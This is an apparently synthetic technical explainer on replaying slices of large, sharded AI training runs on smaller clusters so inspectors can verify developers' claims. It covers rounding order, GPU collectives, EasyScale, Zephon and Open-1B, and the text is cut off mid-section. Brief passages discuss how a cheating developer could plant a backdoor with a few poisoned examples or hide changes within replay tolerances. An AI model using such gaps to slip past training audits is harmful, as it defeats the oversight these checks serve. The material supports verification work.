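# Replaying parts of large, sharded AI training runs on smaller clusters

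## How a sharded training step is computed and what an inspector repeats

Developers train the largest AI models on clusters of thousands of accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that do arithmetic on large arrays of numbers quickly. An outsider cannot tell from the finished model which data and code went into it, so checking the developer's account takes other evidence. One possible source is a replay, for which the developer declares how the run went and hands over, or commits to, the run's code, data, logs and saved states. An inspector loads one of the saved states, repeats the next stretch of training on a much smaller cluster, and checks whether the result matches the developer's record. This works only if an honestly reported computation gives the same result when repeated. On a large cluster it may not, because computers round after every addition, so the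 result depends on the order of the additions. That order is set by how the developer divides the work among the chips.

Most demand for replays comes from people who work on rules for AI development, because such rules mean little if nobody can check what a company or state has trained. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally log a copy of the model in their memory and that developers keep a transcript of each run. A government or foreign inspectorate could then use the transcript to confirm that retraining would have led to the logged copy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat partial re-running as a form of bookkeeping in which a data centre accounts for its chip-hours and inspectors repeat some of the declared work, so that too few hours remain for a forbidden run.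 Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include it in one of six layers of verification, alongside network taps and whistleblower programmes. Repeating a whole run would take about as much computing as the original, so the inspector repeats only a sample. Both sides must also trust the inspector's machines, because the developer's secrets pass through them and a doctored machine could report a false match. Baker and colleagues therefore list small clusters that rival parties can physically secure together among the open engineering challenges, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". A later proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would have inspectors hash and timestamp all traffic in and out of a data centre. This would provide raw evidence of what the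 chips did, but inspectors would need a separate check that the declared work was correct.

### One step on one GPU

A model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, arranged in matrices that form successive layers. Text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If the model is small enough for a single GPU, that GPU sends a batch of tokens through the layers in order and compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next. This is the forward pass, and the average error is the loss. In the backward pass, the GPU works back through the layers and computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight.

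Most of this work is addition. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, and the gradient of a weight in an ordinary layer is a sum with one term for every token in the batch. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* (Tazi, Mom and colleagues, 2025) gives 4 to 60 million tokens as the usual batch size for language models. Any such sum is called a reduction, whether it happens inside one GPU or across several. No GPU can hold the intermediate results of a whole batch, so a GPU processes the batch in small portions called micro-batches, running the forward and backward pass on each in turn and adding up the gradients.

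Developers then usually clip the gradient, so that one odd batch cannot throw the model off course. The training code computes the length of the whole gradient,

norm = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²),

where n is the number of weights. If the norm exceeds a preset limit, the code scales every gradient down by the same factor. For a replay this is awkward. Whenever the limit takes effect, a rounding difference in one gradient can change the norm, and through the norm it can change the update of every weight in the model.

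The optimizer update comes last. The common optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²  
w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here w is the weight, η is the learning rate, and β₁, β₂ and ε are constants. The formulas leave out a correction for the first few steps. Each weight is updated separately, so spreading the weights over different machines does not change the update as long as the gradient is the same. Any difference in the gradient also affects later steps through m and v.

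### Splitting the step over many GPUs

Weights, gradients and optimizer averages take about 16 bytes per weight in the usual mix of number formats. Tazi and colleagues estimate that a model with 70 billion weights needs 1,120 gigabytes, which would fill fourteen 80-gigabyte H100 GPUs before storing any intermediate results. So developers shard the model and its data over many ranks. A rank is one worker process, usually with one GPU, and the parallelism layout is how the run divides its work among the ranks.

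Data parallelism divides the batch among ranks. Each rank holds a copy of the model and computes gradients on its own micro-batches, and the ranks then combine their gradients in an all-reduce. An all-reduce is a collective, meaning a communication operation in which a whole group of ranks takes part. It sums an array from each rank and gives every rank the total. Tazi and colleagues give the example of a batch of 1,024 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, on GPUs that can each fit two sequences at a time. With 128 GPUs, each rank sums the gradients of four micro-batches before the all-reduce. With 512 GPUs, each rank has one micro-batch, and the all-reduce does all the summing across micro-batches. The 512 micro-batches are the same in both cases, but their gradients are grouped differently in the sum. An inspector with eight GPUs could process the same batch by running 64 micro-batches on each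 GPU, but this would produce a third grouping unless the software deliberately reproduced the original one.

Keeping a full copy of the model on every rank wastes memory. A family of methods called ZeRO splits the optimizer averages, then the gradients, then the weights across the data-parallel ranks in successive stages. FSDP is PyTorch's version of the last stage. A reduce-scatter replaces the all-reduce, adding the arrays in the same way but leaving each rank with only one slice of the total.

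Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside a layer. There are two ways to cut a product of matrices A and B, and only one of them cuts a sum:

A · [B₁ B₂] = [AB₁ AB₂]  
[A₁ A₂] · [B₁ over B₂] = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂

In the column split, each GPU computes finished columns of the result, and the GPUs put them side by side. In the row split, each GPU has a partial sum for every entry of the result, and an all-reduce adds the partial sums. A layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has one such all-reduce after its attention part and one after its feed-forward part. In the backward pass, the column split needs the addition instead of the row split. A single GPU computing the whole product would add all the products for an entry in its own order, without forming these partial sums. Some runs also split the normalization steps between these matrix products by position in the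 text, so the GPUs must also add up the gradients of the normalization weights.

Context parallelism divides each sequence of text, so that one rank holds the first stretch and the next rank the second. Most operations process each token separately, so the split does not affect them, but attention at each token also uses the tokens before it. In ring attention, the ranks pass their share of the data around a circle and each computes attention one chunk at a time, which splits the sums inside attention at the chunk boundaries. After the backward pass, the ranks all-reduce their gradients, as data-parallel ranks do.

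Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers among GPUs, for example with layers 1 to 4 on one GPU and 5 to 8 on the next. Each GPU passes its intermediate results to the next without summing values between them. This form of parallelism therefore complicates a replay the least, since one GPU can compute the stages in sequence. It still affects a replay indirectly, because it gives developers a reason to split the batch into more micro-batches, and that split determines how the terms of the gradient sum are grouped. With p stages and m micro-batches, the idle time of a simple pipeline is (p − 1)/m of the useful time, so eight stages with 32 micro-batches have idle time equal to 7/32, or 22 per cent, of the useful time.

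In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Expert parallelism places different experts on different ranks. The ranks exchange tokens, and each expert's gradient is summed over the tokens it receives, in the order they appear in its input.

Large runs combine several of these forms of sharding. Gradient clipping involves all of them, because it uses the norm of the gradient over every weight in the model. Each rank sums the squares of its own share of the gradient, and the ranks then add their subtotals, including across pipeline stages.

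### Why the order of addition changes the result

A number in 32-bit floating point (FP32) has 24 significant binary digits. That is enough for every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. From there to 2²⁵ the format holds only even numbers. A GPU that adds 1 to 2²⁴ cannot store 16,777,217, which lies exactly halfway between the storable neighbours 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last digit of the 24 is zero. Here that is the lower one, and the 1 disappears. Hence:

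(2²⁴ + 1) + 1 = 2²⁴ + 1 = 2²⁴  
2²⁴ + (1 + 1) = 2²⁴ + 2

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose workers A, B and C hold the 32-bit values 2²⁴, 1 and 1 for the same gradient entry. If A and B add their values first, the total is 16,777,216. If B and C add theirs first, it is 16,777,218, the exact sum. Both totals come from correctly executed additions. The same rounding occurs with ordinary gradient values, such as 0.015625 and two values of about 0.0000000009, which are the original three multiplied by 2⁻³⁰.

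The difference is about one part in eight million. It matters because a changed gradient changes the weights, and the next step starts from those weights.

The order of addition can also vary inside a single GPU. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a report on a language model whose training outsiders can audit, describes how a GPU may spread one sum over thousands of parallel lanes and combine them in a hardware-specific pattern, whereas an ordinary processor adds from end to end. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two further complications. Some attention code lets threads add to a shared total whenever they are ready, so the order depends on timing and can change between two runs on the same machine. Software libraries also often hold several implementations of the same operation and choose among them based on the shape of the data, the hardware and timing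 measurements. An inspector who keeps the batch but changes the micro-batch size may therefore change the order of addition within each GPU, before the GPUs exchange any numbers.

### Rings and trees

Between GPUs, the order depends on how the communication library carries out the collective. On NVIDIA hardware this library is usually NCCL. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes its two common methods step by step.

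In a ring all-reduce, each GPU has one predecessor and one successor. With k GPUs, the library cuts the array into k segments, and each GPU starts by sending a different segment to its successor. The successor adds its own values for that segment and passes the subtotal on. After k − 1 hops, every segment is summed across all GPUs. The finished segments then travel round the ring for another k − 1 hops until every GPU has all of them. Each GPU sends only a k-th of the array per hop, which makes good use of limited bandwidth.

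Each segment starts at a different GPU, so its values are added in a different order. If the three workers form a ring from A to B to C and back to A, a segment that starts at A gives (2²⁴ + 1) + 1, which rounds to 2²⁴. One that starts at B gives (1 + 1) + 2²⁴, which is 2²⁴ + 2. One that starts at C gives (1 + 2²⁴) + 1, which also rounds to 2²⁴. So the workers can hold the same three numbers at two places in the gradient and get different sums if those places fall in different thirds of the array. Adding a fourth GPU or lengthening the array moves the boundaries between segments.

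In the reduce phase of a tree all-reduce, the GPUs at the leaves send their arrays to their parents. Each GPU in the middle adds its own array to those from its children and passes the result up, and the root completes the sum. In the broadcast phase, the root sends the sum back down the tree. If GPUs 1 and 2 are children of GPU 0, and GPU 3 is a child of GPU 1, the tree first adds the values of GPUs 3 and 1. No segment of the ring 0–1–2–3 starts with that pair. NCCL branches the tree only between machines and links the GPUs within each machine in a chain. It also builds two trees at once, arranged so that a machine that does the adding in one is only a leaf in the other.

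The library normally chooses the method. According to Rhyner and colleagues, it bases the choice on message size, the number of GPUs and the network's topology. In benchmarks on sixteen machines, Hu and colleagues found the ring faster for large messages and the tree faster for small ones, and they advise users to leave the choice to the library in most cases. Their advice is sound for speed, but the same training code may add numbers in a different order, without warning, when an inspector runs it on a smaller cluster. NCCL also splits each array over several parallel channels, whose number varies with message size and bandwidth. On some networks the switches do part of the adding, and an inspector without such switches cannot run that method. The version of NCCL matters too, because release 2.23 added an algorithm missing from 2.19.1, the version Hu and colleagues analysed.

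A developer can at least observe the choice between the tree and ring methods. The profiler *Snoopie* (2026) displays the traffic between GPUs. In its demonstration with eight GPUs, the first and last handle visibly less data under the tree method, as expected at the ends of a chain, while the load is nearly even under the ring method. If a developer supplied this kind of record with a declared run, or pinned the method in the run's settings, the inspector would have less to guess.

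### What the inspector repeats

A checkpoint is a saved training state. To replay from one, an inspector needs the weights, the two averages per weight that Adam uses to compute the next update, the run's position in the data, and the state of its random number generators. At four bytes each for the weight and the two averages, a checkpoint of a 70-billion-weight model takes up 840 gigabytes, so developers cannot keep one for every step. Donaghy and colleagues published a checkpoint for every 100 training steps of a model with 1.6 billion weights.

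A segment is the stretch of training steps between two recorded states. To replay a segment, an inspector loads its starting state, runs its steps again on the same data, and compares the result with the recorded end state. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientific training runs, gives a compact example. For each segment, the scientist records the starting checkpoint, the batch indices and the weights at the end. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the data), the scientist condenses that epoch's checkpoints into one short digest and posts it to a public ledger. The segments to replay are drawn at random only after the digest is posted, for example using the ledger's next block, so a cheating scientist cannot know in advance which segments to prepare.

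If a developer has forged one segment in twenty, 60 random replays will hit at least one forgery with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, about 95 per cent. But if only one segment out of a thousand is forged, the same number of replays will find it 6 per cent of the time. Donaghy and colleagues worry about this second case, since a handful of poisoned training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off). They propose that many independent auditors share out the steps until they have covered the whole run.

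An inspector also needs a rule for what counts as a match. *SciCheck* tolerates small deviations and measures the distance between the replayed and recorded weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. The alternative is a state hash, a short digest of the weights, optimizer state or gradients, which a developer can record at every step using almost no storage. Changing one bit gives an entirely different hash, so hashes match only if the replay is bitwise identical, and they can't distinguish a rounding difference from fraud. A tolerance avoids that false alarm, but it also lets a cheat hide changes as large as the honest rounding drift it must allow for. A tolerance is good enough if that drift is small compared with anything a cheat would want to do, which is far from obvious for a backdoor that needs only a few examples.

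How hard it is to get bitwise identity depends on what changes between the run and the replay. The easiest case is run-to-run determinism, where the same software on the same hardware in the same layout gives the same bits each time. Rhyner and colleagues point out that for this, a reduction needs only a repeatable order, no matter which. Many frameworks offer a deterministic mode that provides it.

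Layout invariance means getting the same bits when the number or arrangement of ranks changes. Adding in a repeatable order is not enough, because each layout has its own order. The software must either impose one order on all layouts or add without intermediate rounding, so that the order doesn't matter. The data must match too, and Donaghy and colleagues note that conventional data loaders hand out batches in a different order when the number of data-parallel workers changes, so the replay would train on different text at the same step.

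The strictest requirement is to reproduce the same bits on another make of chip. Even when two chips add numbers in the same order, their results can differ because they round individual operations differently. Donaghy and colleagues list several causes of such differences. Some hardware computes a × b + c in one instruction that rounds once, and some in two that round twice. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Random number generators from different vendors produce different sequences from the same seed. Rhyner and colleagues add that, in the low-precision formats that now make training cheaper, vendors also round the intermediate results of matrix products differently.

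An inspector who has fewer GPUs than the developer, but of the same kind, can ignore differences between makes and replay the run faithfully in one of two ways. The first is to keep the declared layout and have each GPU do the work of several original ranks in turn, as "virtual ranks". The inspector's software must then add their results exactly as the original collectives did, segment by segment. This requires only run-to-run determinism from the chips, but it also requires a complete record of the original order of addition. The second is to reshard the checkpoint (redistribute the saved state over the available GPUs) and replay that part of the run in whatever layout fits. This is simpler for the inspector, but it reproduces the original bit for bit only if the developer used layout-invariant arithmetic from the start of training.

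## EasyScale: running a fixed number of logical workers on fewer GPUs

The idea of having one GPU do the work of several ranks comes from cluster scheduling, which aims to keep expensive machines busy. *EasyScale* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that lets a data-parallel job shrink or grow while it runs and still produce, bit for bit, the weights of a job with a fixed number of GPUs. The system was meant to let training jobs use idle GPUs in a shared cluster. An inspector can use the same property, since a replay on a small cluster is a training job that has shrunk.

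Earlier software could resize jobs, but it changed the training to suit the number of GPUs. TorchElastic scaled the batch size and learning rate with the GPU count, and Pollux set both automatically. Li and colleagues used each to train a small image classifier on one, two, four and eight GPUs, with the same random seed and otherwise the same settings. After 100 passes through the data, overall accuracy varied by 0.6 percentage points under TorchElastic and 2.8 under Pollux. For single image classes, the gaps reached 7.4 and 17.3 points. These gaps have little to do with rounding, and an inspector who let such software choose the settings would be training a different model.

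### Four workers on two GPUs

DDP, PyTorch's standard software for data parallelism, starts one worker process per GPU. EasyScale instead has the user choose a number of logical workers at the start, which stays fixed however many GPUs the job has. Each logical worker (an "EasyScaleThread") does the work of one DDP worker, so an inspector can treat it as a virtual rank.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a job of four workers that moves from four GPUs to two. The obvious solution is to start two worker processes on each remaining GPU and run them side by side, but then each GPU has to hold two sets of intermediate results at once. Every process also needs about 750 megabytes for its connection to the GPU, so sixteen of them would take up 12 of the 16 gigabytes on a smaller V100. EasyScale instead runs one process per GPU and lets the logical workers take turns. A training step on GPUs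 A and B then goes like this:

1. GPU A runs the forward and backward pass on worker 0's share of the batch, while GPU B does the same for worker 2.
2. GPU A copies worker 0's gradient to the computer's main memory and meanwhile starts on worker 1. GPU B moves on to worker 3.
3. Once all four gradients are ready, an all-reduce adds them as four separate contributions.
4. Each GPU updates its single copy of the weights.

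Workers on the same GPU can take turns with little overhead. They share the weights and optimizer averages, which don't change until the end of the step, and their intermediate results are discarded after each backward pass. Switching workers therefore requires moving only the gradients and a small amount of state that belongs to each worker.

This small state includes the state of the random number generator that dropout uses to choose which values to set to zero during training, and the running averages that batch normalization keeps of the data a worker has processed. If workers 0 and 1 shared a generator, worker 1 would continue from where worker 0 stopped, and dropout would remove different values than in the original run. EasyScale therefore keeps a separate state for each logical worker and swaps it in at the start of the worker's turn.

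Each worker also keeps its place in the data. In the first step the four workers take batches 0 to 3 and in the second step batches 4 to 7, so GPU A processes batches 0 and 1, then 4 and 5. Helper processes prepare these batches ahead of time and use random numbers to crop or rotate images, so their random number generators are usually some steps ahead of the GPU. If a checkpoint stored only the generators' current state, the random sequence would resume at the wrong point. EasyScale therefore keeps a queue with the generator state for every batch that the GPU has not yet used, and saves it in the checkpoint.

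### Why the buckets have to be recorded

Even with all this in place, a resized job could still diverge from DDP because of how DDP groups gradients for communication. DDP packs the gradients of many weight matrices into larger arrays, called buckets, and runs one all-reduce per bucket instead of one per matrix. At the start of a job, it fills the buckets by going backwards through the model's operations. After the first batch, it refills them in the order in which the gradients became ready. A job that restarts on a new number of GPUs goes back to the initial packing, so its first step uses different buckets from those of an uninterrupted run.

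In a ring all-reduce, an entry's position in the array determines which worker's value comes first in the sum, and so how the sum rounds. With four workers, the ring splits a bucket of 400 entries into quarters. If repacking moves an entry from position 90 to 110, the entry lands in the next quarter, where the sum starts at worker 1 instead of worker 0. If the workers hold 2²⁴, 1, 1 and 1 for that entry, the total changes from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 4.

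EasyScale saves a list of the gradients in each bucket to the checkpoint, rebuilds the buckets from that list before the first resumed step, and turns off later repacking. Each logical worker also keeps a fixed virtual rank in the all-reduce. Without fixed ranks, each of the two GPUs might add its own workers' gradients first, giving (g₀ + g₁) + (g₂ + g₃), whereas the original ring added the four one after another.

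An inspector who wants to replay a DDP run bit for bit needs the list of buckets, which is tiny compared with the weights. A developer who never saved the list may be unable to reconstruct it later, because the packing depended on the order in which gradients happened to become ready.

### What the tests found

The remaining differences that Li and colleagues found come from kernels, the alternative implementations of an operation that software libraries choose between. EasyScale handles all these sources of difference at three levels. D0 fixes the random states and allows only deterministic kernels, which covers repeated runs on the same number of GPUs. D1 adds the virtual ranks and recorded buckets, so that the number of GPUs can change. D2 forces the same kernels on every GPU type.

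EasyScale tested the levels by training eight models with four logical workers each, for 100 batches on four V100 GPUs, 100 on two V100s, and 100 on one V100 and two older P100s. The table shows whether the training loss equalled that of a reference run, which used DDP on four V100s throughout.

| Level | Four V100s | Two V100s | One V100, two P100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | identical | different | different |
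| D1 | identical | identical | different |
| D1 + D2 | identical | identical | identical |

The D0 row confirms that the buckets matter, since the loss went wrong as soon as the job restarted without them. The test is somewhat indirect evidence that the weights were identical, because Li and colleagues compared the last worker's loss rather than digests of the weights. They plotted the curves for two of the eight models and reported that the other six behaved similarly. Still, a rounding difference would normally show up in the loss within a few hundred steps, as it did under D0.

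The guarantee barely slows training on a single GPU type. For the recommendation model and the three transformers tested, the overhead was under 1 per cent, even with D2 on. The four convolutional networks, which process images with small sliding filters, also ran at nearly full speed under D1, but with D2 their overhead averaged 236 per cent because EasyScale had to turn off NVIDIA's optimized convolution kernels.

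The reference run in the bottom row of the table used the same hardware-neutral kernels as EasyScale, so an inspector could use D2 only if the developer had trained with those kernels from the beginning. Few developers would accept that slowdown for a convolutional network. Newer hardware may rule out D2 altogether. On Ampere GPUs such as the A100, NVIDIA's matrix library chose its kernels by internal rules and offered no public way to fix the choice, so Li and colleagues thought these GPUs could hardly reproduce the results of earlier ones. It is safer for the inspector to use the same type of GPU as the developer.

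Running workers in turn on one GPU saves memory but is slightly slower than running them side by side. In Li and colleagues' tests on one V100, running them side by side was up to 11 per cent faster, but with ResNet50 the GPU ran out of memory beyond eight workers. Under EasyScale, memory use stayed flat as workers were added, and the GPU processed about the same number of images per second. A GPU that replaces eight therefore takes about eight times as long per step, so the replay uses roughly as many GPU-hours as the original segment, and the main drawback for the inspector is the longer wait.

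### The same text at the same step

A replay needs the same training examples as the original run, as well as the recorded buckets and random states. EasyScale assumes that every example in the dataset has a fixed index, so its sampler can compute which examples each logical worker needs at step 5,000 without going through the earlier steps.

Data loaders for language models often tokenize documents on the fly, split long ones, pack short ones together into fixed-length sequences, and mix several sources in set proportions. The data at step 5,000 then depends on the length of every earlier document and on how the loader packed them. *ZEPHON* (Böther, Wills and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how these effects persist with a packer that has two containers of capacity 10 and receives pieces of length 3. If one container starts half full instead of empty, the packer eventually finishes sequences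 in the same repeating pattern, but it stays permanently out of phase with a packer that started empty, even though every later piece is the same.

Zephon is a data loader built to deliver the same global batches, in the same order, when the number of GPUs changes. The user divides the data into a fixed number of streams, called lanes, which play roughly the same role as EasyScale's logical workers. Each lane has its own packing and shuffling state, and every training step takes the same number of examples from each lane. With four lanes, two GPUs read two lanes each and four GPUs read one lane each, so the batch contains the same examples in both cases.

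This works only if the number of GPUs (strictly, of data-parallel copies of the model) divides the number of lanes evenly and each lane supplies a whole number of micro-batches per step. In one of their tests, Böther and colleagues trained a text model with 448 sequences per step, in micro-batches of seven, on up to 64 GPUs. The only number of lanes that meets both conditions there is 64. With 64 GPUs, each processes one micro-batch per step, and with eight GPUs, each reads eight lanes and processes eight micro-batches in turn.

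Zephon can resume from a checkpoint without rereading the data from the beginning. It empties and resets the packers at regular intervals, and the checkpoint stores pointers to the examples that were still in the pipeline. These pointers take up about 3 megabytes whether the run is at step 1,000 or step 10,000. Resuming is slower on a smaller cluster because each GPU has to restore more lanes. In a test with eight data-loading processes, the first batch arrived after about 50 seconds with one lane per process and after 403 seconds with 64 lanes. An inspector replaying a 512-lane run on eight GPUs would wait nearly seven minutes before each segment, which is tolerable if segments are long.

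Böther and colleagues tested how much data order matters by training a text model with one billion weights on 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPUs, once with an ordinary loader and once with Zephon. Each run covered 20 billion tokens, and they repeated every run with a second random seed. With the ordinary loader, scores on one set of language benchmarks differed by 0.92 percentage points between the best and worst GPU counts. With Zephon the gap was 0.06 points, well below the 0.2 points that researchers in the field treat as a tie. On a second set of benchmarks, the gap was 0.56 points with the ordinary loader and 0.007 points with Zephon.

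In a shorter experiment, Böther and colleagues trained a model for images and text with 2.1 billion weights for 300 steps on the same four GPU counts, using full 32-bit precision and every deterministic setting that NVIDIA's software offers. Zephon delivered identical global batches in all four runs, and the average difference between their loss curves was 5.84 times smaller than with an in-house loader that lacked this guarantee. The curves still differed because the number of GPUs determines how the micro-batch gradients are grouped in the sum, which changes the order of addition. Böther and colleagues state that they guarantee only identical batches for this reason, and add that the curves can drift further apart at lower precision.

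So an inspector who compares hashes needs both a fixed data order and a fixed order of addition. Zephon's results are more encouraging for an inspector who tolerates small deviations, because they suggest that most of the visible drift between GPU counts comes from the data and can be avoided.

### Models that do not fit on one GPU

EasyScale reproduces only data parallelism. Li and colleagues left other ways of dividing a model to future work. Every GPU must therefore hold the complete model, its gradients and its optimizer averages. At 16 bytes per weight, the 32-gigabyte V100s in their tests can hold at most two billion weights, even without any intermediate results.

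More memory would help only up to a point, because the turn-taking relies on data parallelism. Data-parallel workers do not depend on each other until the end of a step, so one can finish before the next begins. Tensor-parallel ranks have to add partial sums inside every layer, so a virtual rank would have to wait at each addition until the same GPU had brought the other ranks to that point. The ranks also hold different slices of the weights, so the GPU would have to swap those too, instead of sharing one copy.

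Researchers have since mostly looked for layout changes that affect the arithmetic less. Xiao, who worked on EasyScale, returned to the problem with Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) in *FlexTrain*. Their preferred way to resize a job is to change the number of pipeline stages, which moves whole layers between GPUs and leaves every sum unchanged. In their tests, the loss stayed bitwise identical. When they changed the number of data-parallel workers instead, the loss visibly diverged, so they offer this option only to users who accept the difference. With both kinds of resizing, the speedup over fixed-size jobs reaches 2.27 times, compared with 1.73 times with pipeline changes alone.

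An inspector could use the same shortcut, but it can only reduce the GPU count so far. For example, a run on 512 GPUs might have 64 data-parallel copies of the model, each spread over eight pipeline stages. Merging the stages brings this down to 64 GPUs, if one GPU can handle all the layers. Using fewer than 64 requires a GPU to imitate several data-parallel ranks and add their gradients in the original order.

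Other work concentrates on moving the training state correctly, which is necessary for a replay but not sufficient. *LiveR* (2026) rearranges a running job without a full restart. In one test, it moved a model with 1.7 billion weights from two pipeline stages with two tensor-parallel ranks each to a single stage with four. Every number in the moved state was exactly right. The only evidence that the following steps matched is that the loss and gradient norm curves look the same as before, and tensor parallelism with four ranks adds different partial sums than with two, which can change the rounding. *ElasWave* (2025) covers jobs that lose a machine. It moves the lost layers or micro-batches to other machines along with their random number states, so that dropout removes the same values, but according to the paper, the changed order of addition may leave a small difference.

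Two of the projects from 2026 aim for bitwise identity beyond plain data parallelism. Rhyner and colleagues change the arithmetic so that the layout no longer affects the sums. Donaghy and colleagues stay closer to EasyScale by replaying the work of many GPUs on one device and adding the gradients of the model's copies in the same pairs as the original cluster did.

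## Open-1B: replaying a 48-GPU training step on one device

Replaying an EasyScale job depends on a list of buckets that the job saved while it ran. A developer can instead fix the order of every addition before training starts, using rules simple enough for one device to follow later. Gensyn, which makes tools for re-running AI models so that outsiders can check their output, has tried this with a language model called Open-1B. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn released it in September 2026 and claim that anyone can repeat any step of its training on ordinary hardware and get the same result, bit for bit.

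### The single-GPU groundwork

Five of them had earlier worked on *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a way to settle disputes over outsourced training. A client pays several untrusted companies to do the same training job, and if the results differ, a referee with little computing power must find out who is wrong. The companies send hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee looks for the first checkpoint on which they disagree. The companies then re-run only the stretch before it and hash more often, until the dispute narrows to one training step and finally to one operation within it, such as a matrix product. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints per round, the re-running adds less than 6 per cent to the job.

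All this fails if two honest companies with different GPUs get different bits, so Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library of common operations that add numbers in the same order on every chip. In a matrix product, the GPU still computes many entries in parallel, but RepOps adds the terms within each entry one after another. Multiplying large matrices this way took about 35 per cent longer than with NVIDIA's own code on one GPU type and 60 to 70 per cent longer on another. Training a Llama model with about one billion weights took 67 per cent longer with RepOps on an A100.

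The 2025 version worked only when each party ran the program on a single GPU. Arun and colleagues expected the same principle to work for sums between GPUs but left the design to future work.

### The run

Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, which has 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. They used 48 H100 GPUs in six nodes (machines) rented from Google's cloud service. The run lasted 29.5 days, with 27.8 spent on training and the rest on failures and engineering problems. For most of its 80,957 steps, the batch contained 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 4.72 million tokens. Each GPU processed 24 of these sequences, in six micro-batches of four.

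The layout uses data parallelism at two levels. Within a node, FSDP gives each of the eight GPUs one-eighth of the weights, gradients and optimizer averages, so each node holds one complete copy of the model. After the backward pass, a reduce-scatter sums the gradients across the eight GPUs in each node, and an all-reduce then sums the results across the six nodes. The run used no tensor, pipeline or context parallelism, which makes it fairly easy to replay.

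Donaghy and colleagues published a checkpoint for every 100th step, along with the dataset, the training code and a state hash for every step. Each checkpoint should take up about 16 gigabytes, with two bytes per weight for the weights and eight for Adam's two averages. The published checkpoints would therefore total about 13 terabytes, whereas saving one at every step would have taken 1.3 petabytes. The hashes cover each GPU's data batch and its share of the weights, gradients and optimizer averages. Hashing the averages helps reveal small differences, because the run stores them in 32 bits but rounds the weights to 16 bits after every update. A last-bit difference in a gradient could change the averages at once but leave the weights unchanged for some time.

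### Fixing the order inside each GPU and in the data

Donaghy and colleagues extended RepOps, which handles the arithmetic inside a GPU, to CPUs and Apple's GPUs. Where chips differ by design, the library uses behaviour that all of them can produce. It computes a × b + c as two separately rounded operations everywhere, and it replaces extremely small numbers with zero on NVIDIA hardware because Apple's GPUs do so. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the numbers don't depend on how the work is split over parallel lanes. Open-1B trains without dropout and needs random numbers mainly for its starting weights, which an inspector can regenerate from the published seed.

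Most of the model's matrix products use 8-bit integers and accumulate in 32-bit integers. Integer addition never rounds, so these sums don't depend on the order of the terms or the make of the chip. They also avoid a weakness of the original RepOps, which, as Rhyner and colleagues point out, assumed that all chips round alike. Sums still round in the normalization steps, in parts of attention, in the loss, and wherever the run adds the gradients of micro-batches and GPUs.

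The order of the data must also be fixed. Donaghy and colleagues define the training text as one long stream that depends only on the seed and the list of files. One random generator picks which of the four sources supplies the next document, and others shuffle the files and the documents within them. The loader joins the documents end to end and cuts the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens, enough for 4,096 predictions. Each step takes the next 1,152 windows, and each GPU reads every 48th window, starting at its rank. Rank 13 therefore reads 24 windows, beginning with the 13th, 61st and 109th of the step, counting from zero. To resume, the loader needs only the number of documents used from each source, the state of the generator that picks the source, and the unfinished window.

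The number of GPUs does not change which text a step uses, but it does change how the text is grouped. If 24 GPUs shared the step, rank 13 would read windows 13, 37 and 61, so its micro-batches would contain different sequences and the gradient sum would group its terms differently. An inspector therefore has to assign the windows as if there were 48 GPUs, however many are available.

### Fixing the order between GPUs

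The third order is the order of addition in the collectives. By default, FSDP's reduce-scatter uses NCCL, which adds in an order that varies with the layout. When Donaghy and colleagues added the same eight gradients on a single device, the result differed from NCCL's by about one part in 10¹¹, which is enough to change a hash.

They replaced this collective with one that separates copying from adding. Each GPU cuts its gradient into eight slices and sends slice 0 to GPU 0, slice 1 to GPU 1, and so on. Each GPU then has eight versions of its own slice and adds them in order of the sender's number, from 0 to 7. Unlike in a ring, this order is the same for every entry of the gradient. Each GPU sends seven-eighths of its gradient, the same amount as in a ring.

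Between nodes, Donaghy and colleagues use recursive doubling. Nodes 0 and 1 exchange their sums and add them, as do nodes 2 and 3. The two pairs then do the same, so all four nodes hold (g₀ + g₁) + (g₂ + g₃), where gᵢ is node i's gradient. Nodes 4 and 5 add their sums separately. The cluster adds their result to the sum from the first four nodes and sends the total to every node. With this pairing, the order of addition depends only on the number of nodes, not on message size or network conditions.

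Averaging six gradients means dividing their sum by six, and the result can depend on how the division is done. An ordinary processor divides and rounds once, but NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6, which can change the last digit. In FP32, dividing 5 by 6 gives 0.83333331, while multiplying 5 by the rounded 1/6 gives 0.83333337. The two methods always agree when the divisor is a power of two, such as the eight GPUs in a node, but they can differ for six nodes or six micro-batches. To get the same result, both the cluster and the replay multiply by the same precomputed reciprocal.

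### Imitating the GPUs in turn

With the three orders fixed, a single device can repeat a step by acting as 48 virtual ranks, one after another. Rank 0 is GPU 0 of node 0, rank 8 is GPU 0 of node 1, and rank 13 is GPU 5 of node 1. The audit algorithm goes through them in that order:

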